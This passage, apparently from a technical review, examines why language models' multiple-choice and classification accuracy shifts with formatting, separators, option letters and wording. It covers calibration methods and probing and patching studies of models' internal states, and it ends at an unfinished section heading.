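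The results for single-character separators are also mixed. Gemma-2-9B did best on ARC-Challenge with an ordinary line break, which fits the unfamiliarity explanation. The exclamation mark's success on MMLU doesn't fit it, because exclamation marks are surely much rarer than line breaks between exam questions.

### A rival to the shortcut explanation or a form of it

Dependence on a familiar layout can look the same as reliance on a shortcut, since in both cases the model fails when the layout changes. They differ in how the model gets the right answer in the familiar layout. Suppose a model answers the toy question about "lazy" and "dog" correctly with lettered options and wrongly with Roman numerals. It may be tracking the order of the words in the lettered version, in which case it has a real but narrow ability that the numerals disrupt. Or it may be choosing a letter that is usually right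 in that layout, in which case it is using a shortcut and the layout is one of the cues.

An evaluator can separate these possibilities by changing the content, but not by changing the layout again. For example, they could keep the familiar lettered options and replace the text with "the dog is lazy". A model that tracks word order should now choose "dog", whereas one that favours a letter or picks the adjective will often answer incorrectly after such changes. Training on several formats, as in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), may make a model more consistent, but consistency alone wouldn't show which method it used before.

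In an intermediate case, the model has learned a separate procedure for each common layout. Each procedure might track word order properly and work on any sentence, but fail on a new layout. Whether such a model is competent depends on whether the task includes handling new layouts. A question about word order doesn't seem to include this, so the failure is better described as a limit on where the model can use its ability. But coping with unfamiliar layouts is a large part of some other abilities, for example reading untidy documents.

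## Task demands and answer biases that hide what a model knows

According to the performance explanation, a model can solve the task, but something else prevents it from answering correctly. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers often use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away a model's successes, but rarely to excuse its failures. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

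Auxiliary task demands can hide what a model knows. These are requirements that lower performance but are conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An example from formatting is the ban on markdown symbols that Phi-4 broke in its JSON replies.

A format can also hide what a model knows by limiting its computation. A model does a fixed amount of work before each token, so a format that requires the option letter immediately makes it solve the whole problem in one pass. A format with room for working lets the model build on each step it writes. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model that can repeat an internal step before it answers. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who is putting glow sticks into jars and needs larger jars. It preferred "jars" after few repetitions but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more,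 although the prompt stayed the same.

Finally, one mechanism inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, can learn a general method but still get new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere with it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice format, a bias towards answering "A" could override a correct solution when the right option is C.

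### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Grammar tests show the effect of a task demand clearly, because an evaluator can test the same knowledge in two ways. The first is to check whether the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The second is to number the two sentences, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". For the second test, the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and convert the result into a number.

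*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model a question. The tests used 735 pairs of sentences, as well as tasks where the model had to predict the last word of a sentence or choose the more plausible of two endings. The models were three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all now long out of date. Direct measurement nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less when the task or the question was further from ordinary next-word prediction. A wrong answer to "Which sentence is better?" is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammatical pattern being tested.

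The linguist Roni Katzir takes the opposite view, that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because it can't benefit from extra time or resources. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as evidence of its competence, and its replies to prompts as performance. They add that solved examples or written reasoning can correct a model's mistakes, which counts against Katzir's premise. Their proposal is harder to apply outside grammar. The probability of a full answer to a science question also depends on the answer's length and how common its words are, so it doesn't directly measure what the model knows.

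### How the gap changes with model size

If task demands hide abilities, they should hide more in weaker models, as they do in young children. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the "demand gap" as a difference in log odds,

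$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}},$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy under the less demanding method and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy under the more demanding one. For word prediction, they used the difference in the log-probability of the correct word.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction, analogies between patterns of digits and, only just, grammar ($p = 0.046$), but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost \$13 together and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat, the coat costs \$1.50, not \$3. Hu and Frank also tested analogies and word prediction on ten versions of OLMo 7B saved at different points in training, and the less demanding method revealed these abilities earlier in training.

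Guessing may account for part of the gap on the analogies and puzzles. The less demanding method compared a fixed set of answers, while the more demanding one required the model to write an answer. A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, but it will hardly ever write the right one by luck. On the puzzles, the smaller models scored the correct answer slightly higher than the tempting one, but they scored odd answers higher than both, so this is weak evidence of a hidden ability to solve them. Guessing is not a problem for the results on word prediction and grammar.

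Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. Their results also only partly fit formatting effects. If task demands were the main cause of format sensitivity, larger models should be clearly steadier, but when Su and colleagues varied the separator on CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B was less steady than the 8-billion-parameter version.

### When a helpful cue is also a bias

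A change can raise accuracy without removing an obstacle. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and someone else then moves it. A character who didn't see the move should expect the object in its original place, and one who did should expect it in the new place. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 models 192 versions of such stories and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two locations. Some versions ended with what the character "thinks", and others with where the character "goes to get" the object.

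The table, calculated from their accuracy figures for two OLMo 2 base models, gives the share of stories in which the model chose the original location. A perfect model would choose it in 100% of stories in the first column and 0% in the second.

| Model and wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% |
| 13 billion parameters, "thinks" | 94% | 81% |
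| 32 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% |
| 32 billion parameters, "thinks" | 98% | 65% |

The wording "thinks" mostly pushed the models towards the original location, whatever the character had seen. In the 13-billion-parameter model, what the character saw changed the choice by 44 points with "goes to get" but by only 13 with "thinks". Judging only by the first column, "thinks" would seem to uncover an ability that "goes to get" had hidden.

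Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often signals a mistaken belief in ordinary text, and that this association interferes with the models' social reasoning. When they added the internal difference between the two wordings to another OLMo 2 model's activations, its answers shifted in the expected direction, so the association does influence answers. This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that the bias is hiding social reasoning. The experiment changed wording rather than formatting, but researchers studying formatting also need to test cases where a bias would help the model as well as cases where it would hurt.

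### Preferences for a letter, a position or a label

A model can favor one answer option regardless of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU questions with the correct answers spread equally over the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When they moved every correct answer to A, the model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 favored C, and its accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on where the correct answers were.

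The option labelled D usually comes last, so a model that favours it could be favouring either the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests that the model mainly favoured certain letters.

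Other models remained biased toward certain positions after the letters were removed, and Llama-2-13B's bias rose from 7.5 points to 9.6. But for models with public weights, removing the letters also meant scoring the full text of each option, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the letters.

Newer models still have such preferences. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to make A the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B or C. When prompted to write options without letters, the models put the correct answer closer to the first position. Because the models were writing the questions, their preferences can't result from failing to answer them.

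*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is much weaker in larger models, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduces it in almost all of them. The same instruction had little effect on GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study. The newer result fits the idea of a limit on computation, because a preference for a letter matters less once the model has worked out the answer. Solved examples help less reliably. One standard set of five made the bias worse in some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because the correct answers were unevenly spread across the letters.

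A model can favour some label words in the same way. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the solved examples, appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in ordinary text. When sorting descriptions into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reversing the order of two solved examples, one positive and one negative, cut the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%.

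### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

Calibration, in this context, means estimating a model's preference for each answer and correcting for it. Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and its solved examples but replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". GPT-3 should then have had no reason to favour either label, but in one case it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction, as *RBCorr* (2026) explains, amounts to dividing each answer's probability by its probability after such content-free inputs. If $p_i$ is the original probability and $c_i$ the content-free one, the corrected probability is

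$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}.$$

A review that originally had a 60% probability of being positive would come out at 48%, so the answer would change to "Negative".

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the correction to labels of several tokens, such as "II" in the toy question. It first adjusts for length, then divides by the content-free probability of the whole label.

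PriDe, a method Zheng and colleagues developed for option letters, uses real questions with their options in several orders instead of "N/A". It assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the model's preference for the letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it. Rotating the options puts each one beside each letter once, so the options affect every letter equally over the full set of rotations, and the remaining differences between letters reflect the model's preferences.

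Suppose a question asks which planet is the largest, and the model's beliefs are 0.6 for Jupiter, 0.2 for Saturn, and 0.1 each for Mars and Venus. Suppose also that its preferences for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. An evaluator sees only the resulting letter probabilities:

| Options in order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, Mars, Venus, Jupiter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
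| Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0.571 | 0.095 |
| Venus, Jupiter, Saturn, Mars | 0.227 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.045 |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Mars, Venus | 0.811 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.027 |

In the first order, the model answers A, Saturn, although Jupiter would be more probable without the letter preferences. In the other three, it answers correctly. To estimate the preference for A, the evaluator multiplies the four numbers in column A and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.385. The same calculation gives 0.154 for B and C and 0.077 for D. Dividing each result by their sum gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the preferences assumed at the start.

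Dividing the first row by these preferences gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the corrected answer is Jupiter. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. To save time, PriDe estimates the preferences on a small share of the questions and applies their average to the rest.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* compares this kind of correction with another method, which runs every question twice, once with the options in their original order and once in reverse. The method multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. In the example this also gives Jupiter, but it doesn't completely remove the preference for some letters over others. Across the two runs, the first and last options each get the letters A and D, and the middle two each get B and C, so the preferences cancel only if the product for A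 and D equals the product for B and C.

### How much calibration recovers

On one set of film reviews, GPT-3 answered "Positive" too often, but it would have been right 94% of the time if the evaluator had required a probability of at least 68% for "Positive" instead of 50%. Moving the threshold doesn't change which reviews the model rates as more positive than others, so the improvement is good evidence that the model could already tell most of the positive reviews from the negative ones. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several standard calibration methods also just move the threshold when there are two labels.

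Zhao and colleagues also tested calibration on 15 prompt formats for the film reviews, including question-and-answer layouts, conversations, imitation web pages and different label names. Calibration raised the average and the lowest accuracy and reduced the variation between formats, so some of the format sensitivity came from formats shifting the model's preference for a label. Gains on other tasks were uneven. With no solved examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%, but left it at 57.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

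Correcting a fixed preference for certain option letters recovers much less accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, raised accuracy on MMLU by an average of 1.2 points when it estimated the preferences from 5% of the questions. Averaging the probabilities over all four rotations of each question's options raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but took about three and a half times as much computation. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe reduced bias about two-thirds as much as full rotation did, but raised accuracy less than a quarter as much.

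Most of the gain from rotation must therefore come from something else. A model's preference for a letter may vary between questions, or averaging several answers may cancel out mistakes. Individual models can still gain a lot from PriDe, which raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 36.0% to 45.8%, compared with 55.8% with full rotation.

Rotation also can't remove a preference for an option's content, because the preference moves with the content. In the toy question, a model that always picks the adjective would choose "lazy" in any order, and PriDe would count this as the model's belief. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a similar preference for well-known answers. Correcting it raised average accuracy by 27.6 points on questions designed to have a popular wrong answer. Accuracy also rose by 2.2 points in a control where popularity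 did not conflict with the truth, so the correction wasn't simply penalising popular answers. An answer that stays stable after calibration may still come from a shortcut.

### Making the explanation testable

Almost any failure can be blamed on some auxiliary factor, so the performance explanation needs to be falsifiable. The evaluator should name the factor in advance, show that it is independent of the ability, and remove it without supplying the answer. If the model still fails, that factor was not the only obstacle, and suggesting another one afterwards is not enough to keep claiming that the model has a hidden ability.

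Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, show how to name factors in advance and test them separately. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 correctly chose the ice cream only 20% of the time. Pi and colleagues made small additions to the story, each addressing a different possible cause of failure:

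| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anna also looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

They added the last two changes as controls after seeing the other results. The sentence about recognising the label is as long as the one about recognising the contents, so extra length can't explain the rise to 90%. Mentioning a mental state helps, but less than saying specifically that Anna recognises the ice cream.

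These results identify the step at which GPT-4 fails, but the failure still counts against the model. Realising that someone who looks into a clear container knows what it holds is arguably part of reasoning about other minds, so it isn't clearly separate from the ability being tested. The added sentence also gives the model a step it was supposed to work out itself. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack robust, human-like reasoning about minds.

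Independence can be hard to settle in other cases too. Some models solve puzzles about letter patterns in the normal alphabet but do worse with a scrambled one. Defenders of the models attribute the drop to the extra counting that a scrambled alphabet requires. Millière and Rathkopf accept counting as a possible auxiliary factor. But people also have to keep track of positions in the alphabet, so a critic can reply that counting is part of the puzzle.

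A preference for certain answer letters is a much clearer case of an auxiliary factor. It meets all three conditions because an evaluator can measure it on other questions, it has nothing to do with planets or grammar, and PriDe removes it without using any correct answers. But correcting it usually restores only a few right answers, so a real auxiliary factor may explain little of a model's failures.

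Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that an ability was hidden. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy by 15 points without uncovering any knowledge, because the model was already biased toward A. Evaluators should therefore spread the correct answers evenly across the letters, so that a change that only shifts the bias to another letter has little effect on overall accuracy.

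## What the model's internal states show

Researchers who have a model's weights can test the performance explanation more directly than by changing prompts. They can look for the right answer in the model's activations and alter those activations to see whether the reply changes.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A hidden state is the set of activations at one layer and one token position. Attention heads update it with information from earlier positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks update it using only the activations at that position.

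To train a linear probe that detects whether an option is right, a researcher saves the hidden state $h$ at the end of each option in many questions, and labels it 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probe is the formula

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

which multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. If the probe also works on new questions, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

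A model may not use information that a probe can read from its hidden states, so it is still an open question whether LLaMA-2-7B uses the format information in its final layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. They switched off small sets of features, which are patterns in the activations. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in image models that count objects. At one stage, a probe can read the count from a position that summarises the image, but replacing the hidden state there doesn't change the model's prediction.

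Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. With the toy question about "lazy" and "dog", it would work like this:

1. Run the model on a version whose correct answer is A, and save the hidden state at one layer and position.
2. Run it on a version with the two options swapped, so that the correct answer is B.
3. Run the second version again, but overwrite its hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

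If the answer changes from B to A, the saved state contains something that determines the answer. A common measure of the effect is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of A, the score that the model later converts into a probability. If A has a logit of 10 in the first run, 4 in the second and 7 after the patch, faithfulness is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the first run's score. A patch without an effect is weaker evidence than one with an effect, because the model may have a copy of the same information at another position.

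### Choosing an option and attaching its letter

Finding the right answer to a multiple-choice question and producing its letter are separate skills, and a model can have the first without the second. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated them with questions that need no knowledge, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model tested named the colour correctly when it could write the word, so mistakes in the lettered version had to come from the format. The base version of Olmo 7B was close to guessing on the lettered version after 80,000 training steps and almost perfect after 100,000, even though it still did badly on harder benchmarks.

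Wiegreffe and colleagues then used patching to find where the letter comes from. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the last position's hidden state from one prompt to another changed the answer only from layer 24 onwards, and a single attention head was responsible for this effect. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highly there. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave higher scores to A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in late layers (layer 29 in Olmo). This didn't happen with the labels 1 to 4. The late switch fits the unfamiliar-format explanation, since odd labels seem to require an extra conversion with few layers left to complete it. But Wiegreffe and colleagues traced only correct answers,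 so they didn't show that this conversion causes errors, though it could.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier positions in the prompt as well as the last one. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and on colour questions like those above. The colour questions were about "this object" instead of corn, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. They trained probes to identify the winning option from the hidden state at the line break after the last option and at the text "Answer: (" that follows it.

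In an ordinary prompt, the first option is always A, so a probe that identifies the correct option could be detecting either its position or its letter. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, and applied the same probes without retraining them. Suppose the options are white, grey, black and brown, now labelled C, A, D and B, and white is correct. A probe that detects position will still indicate the first option, while one that detects the letter will indicate C, which labels the third option in an ordinary prompt.

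| Where the probe reads | Does it find the winner's place? | Does it find the winner's letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Yes, in the middle layers | No, in any layer |
| "Answer: (" | Not close to the reply | Yes, in the late layers |

The winning option can thus be read from the model's internal states before the model reaches the word "Answer", but its letter can be read only afterwards. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then attach the letter.

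Their patching results support part of this account. The line break at the end of each option carries a signal for whether that option is right. When the researchers changed only this signal to mark a wrong option as right, the models shifted towards that option's letter, with a faithfulness of 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. When they instead matched the options by content, the patch didn't move the answer in the intended direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that the signal is partly tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the option with the matching content was already marked as right, so copying a "right" signal onto it would change little.

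A probe can read the overall winner at the line break after the last option, but the models may not use that signal. Patching it had almost no effect on the answer, and the same kind of patch worked only at the colon and bracket just before the reply. The models may instead work out the winner from the separate marks on each option.

If selection and labelling are separate, changing the labels from letters to numerals could disturb only the labelling, as imagined earlier for the toy question. A preference for certain option letters could enter at the same late stage. Wong and colleagues don't show how often either happens, because they used a single layout and didn't examine biases or trace wrong answers. Shuffling the letters considerably rearranged Qwen's internal representation of the list, while Llama's mostly followed the order of the options. This difference may be one reason why the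 same change of labels affects models differently.

### Ten apples, with and without commas

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) is a rare study of a model's internal states when its answer changes with the separator between words. The task is to count how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by either spaces or commas.

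| Model | Answer with spaces | Answer with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 |

Commas correct the answer in two of the three models that fail with spaces, but only the result for Llama-3.2-3B is secure. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B contradicts Venkatesh's report elsewhere in the paper that no separator helps that model. The comma prompt, as printed, also calls the list "comma-separated", so the instruction changes along with the separator. Venkatesh ruled out the wording as the cause for Llama by putting line breaks or vertical bars between the words without changing the instruction. The model again answered 10.

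Venkatesh argues that the models that fail have the right count, but a late MLP block overwrites it. The main evidence comes from probes and the logit lens. Probes could read the number of apples from the hidden states almost perfectly, even in the layers where the wrong answer emerged. When spaces separated ten apples, the logit lens showed Llama-3.2-3B favouring 10 just before the MLP block in layer 26 and 14 just after it. This block raised the score of 14 relative to 10 with spaces, but lowered it with each of the other separators.

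If the block is the only obstacle, disabling it should restore the right answer. Venkatesh tried this in both Llama models. In the smaller one, where the block is in layer 14, Venkatesh set its output to zero. In the larger one, Venkatesh also tried replacing the output with its average over lists of different words, which disturbs the later layers less.

| Apples in the list | 1B, normal | 1B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to average |
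|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, disabling the block corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The 3B model did better with the averaged output, giving the right count for 11 apples, where it normally answers 14, and coming within one for 10 and 12. The block contributes to the larger model's error, but without it the model has only a rough count.

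The probe results are weaker than they look because the probe may have measured the length of the prompt. Venkatesh trained it on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples. Each apple was one token and nothing else changed, so the prompt's length always gave away the number of apples. The probe could therefore get every count right from any hidden state that reflects how far into the text the model is. A list of nine apples and one banana would separate count from length, since it is as long as a list of ten apples. Venkatesh gave the models this list but doesn't report the probe's result. The models' answers hint that they may confuse the two. When the list was written with spaces, all five models got it wrong, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

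The logit lens also suggests that the 1B model did not have a correct count. Just before the block acted, the model favoured 12 for every list from 8 to 15 apples, so the block replaced one wrong number with another. The 3B model favoured 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so it was right for ten apples partly by luck.

Llama-3.2-3B still provides the best internal evidence here for a performance failure triggered by a separator. The model can count ten apples when something other than a space separates the words, but when only spaces do, a late block helps push it towards the wrong answer. When Venkatesh rephrased the question as "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", the model answered 10 even with spaces, although the block still favoured 14 over 10, so something earlier in the model must also matter. The main comparison uses a single question with greedy decoding, so the ten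 repeated runs behind each result add almost no information.

### An abstract relation that doesn't drive the answer

Larger changes of format raise the different possibility that a model has both a general representation of a task and separate mechanisms for each format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for both in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms, cause and effect, and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Every prompt included solved examples, such as "hot" followed by "cold".

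They ranked the models' attention heads in two ways. The first used patching: they broke the relation in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", then restored each head's normal output in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The second ignored the answer. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and gave the head a high score if prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs regardless of format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a function vector for the first ranking and a concept vector for the second.

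The two rankings had largely different heads at the top. In every model, the two top fives had no heads in common. Among the top hundred, the rankings shared 6 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 28 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The overlap in the smaller model is more than chance would produce, which is about 10 of its 1,024 heads.

Function vectors depended heavily on format. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. The multiple-choice vectors still clustered together when the model had to reply with a word, so the requirement to answer with a letter doesn't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format.

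Opiełka and colleagues then added each kind of vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed an ambiguous prompt, in which some examples gave opposites and others gave French translations. For the word "salty", the model favoured a French translation and gave the opposite, "sweet", a probability of only 2%. The table shows the token whose probability each "opposite" vector raised most, with the gain in percentage points.

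| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open question in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start writing an option label, while the concept vector from the same prompts still favoured the antonym. Across all relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

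The model has a general representation of "opposite", but the heads with the most influence on the answer are mostly other heads, whose outputs mix the relation with the format. These results conflict with the simple version of the shortcut explanation, in which a model has only surface patterns, and with the simple version of the performance explanation, in which the general representation produces the answer unless a format interferes. Patching from one format to another gave the same result, and in all six combinations the most influential heads included some from the function vector and none from the concept vector.

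A model may use different internal mechanisms for different formats without relying on shortcuts. Within multiple-choice prompts, the function vectors still differed between relations, so they carry information about the task. A model could have one sound procedure for finding opposites in open questions and another for multiple choice, which is the intermediate case described under unfamiliar formats. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when the template changes slightly, a model can keep using the same component but in a different way.

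The patching test may also underrate the concept heads. It measures whether a head can restore a relation that the prompt no longer contains, but concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation that is already there, and they had almost no effect without examples of it in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept heads detect the relation and pass it on to the function heads, or form a separate backup that normally has little influence. If they are a backup, a model could represent "opposite" well and still fail in a format where its function heads work poorly.

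*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found concept vectors that represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. This is weak evidence that the model had the right answer internally, because a model can recognise that it has to give an opposite without knowing the opposite of that particular word. The paper found no format-independent representation of "previous" or "next", so such representations may not exist for every relation.

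### A mathematical account of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain in general terms why prompts with the same meaning get different answers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two such prompts produce at the same layer, and let $g$ be the gradient, which records how quickly the log-probability of a token $y$ changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. If the two states are close together, then

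$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx g^\top (h_1 - h_0),$$

and the size of the right-hand side is at most $\|g\| \, \|h_1 - h_0\|$, the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. If this product is small, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu calculated the product for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters and 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose. An image classifier they trained tended to move pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push same-meaning prompts apart, and that this makes some sensitivity hard to avoid.

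The comparison with the image classifier isn't fair. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do this for the language models. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same. Liu and Chu also rely on the approximation when the states are far apart, where it becomes unreliable.

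Even a correct upper limit would show only that a large difference is possible. The actual difference also depends on the angle $\theta$ between the gradient and the change in the hidden state:

$$g^\top (h_1 - h_0) = \|g\| \, \|h_1 - h_0\| \cos\theta.$$

A new separator could move the hidden state a long way at right angles to the gradient without changing the answer. On this account, format sensitivity therefore has three measurable parts: how far the format moves the state, how strongly the answer responds to movement, and whether the movement is in a direction that affects the answer. The upper limit leaves out direction, the part most likely to explain why some formats change an answer and others don't.

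In one of their measurements, small surface edits such as extra spaces, stray capitals and added punctuation usually moved the hidden states further than replacing one to three words with synonyms did, though less than typing errors did. A formatting change that looks trivial to a reader can therefore alter the model's hidden states more than a change of wording does.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the right answer's logit than the question did. A template can raise the logits of all four letters together without changing which is highest, so this variation doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers changed. Large shifts of this kind are to be expected, because some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation.

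One experiment tested whether the distance between two prompts' hidden states causes the model's sensitivity to the prompt, by overwriting one prompt's hidden state with the other's (patching). For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the right answer's log-probability differed between the prompts by an average of 2.49 without patching, so the right answer was typically about 12 times as probable under one prompt as under the other. Patching a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and patching three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. Some reduction is built into the test, because patching makes the two runs more alike and leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again.

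Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, ran a similar test on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, replacing names such as "husband" and "alarm" with symbols such as $X_2$ and $X_3$. This changes the wording, not the layout, and should not change the answer. Copying a late hidden state from the original version into the symbolic one made Qwen2.5-7B give its original answer 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% in a control where the state came from an unrelated question. The effect therefore depends on which question the state came from. It doesn't show that the model's hidden state for the symbolic version already contained the answer, because the copied state may have supplied it.

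Yu also tried to learn a single correction that would convert the hidden states of symbolic prompts into those of the original prompts. No version of it closed the gap on questions about cause and effect, apparently because the difference varied from question to question. If layout changes behave the same way, a fixed adjustment for each format would not be enough to remove their effects.

### Small models, simple tasks and probes that learn

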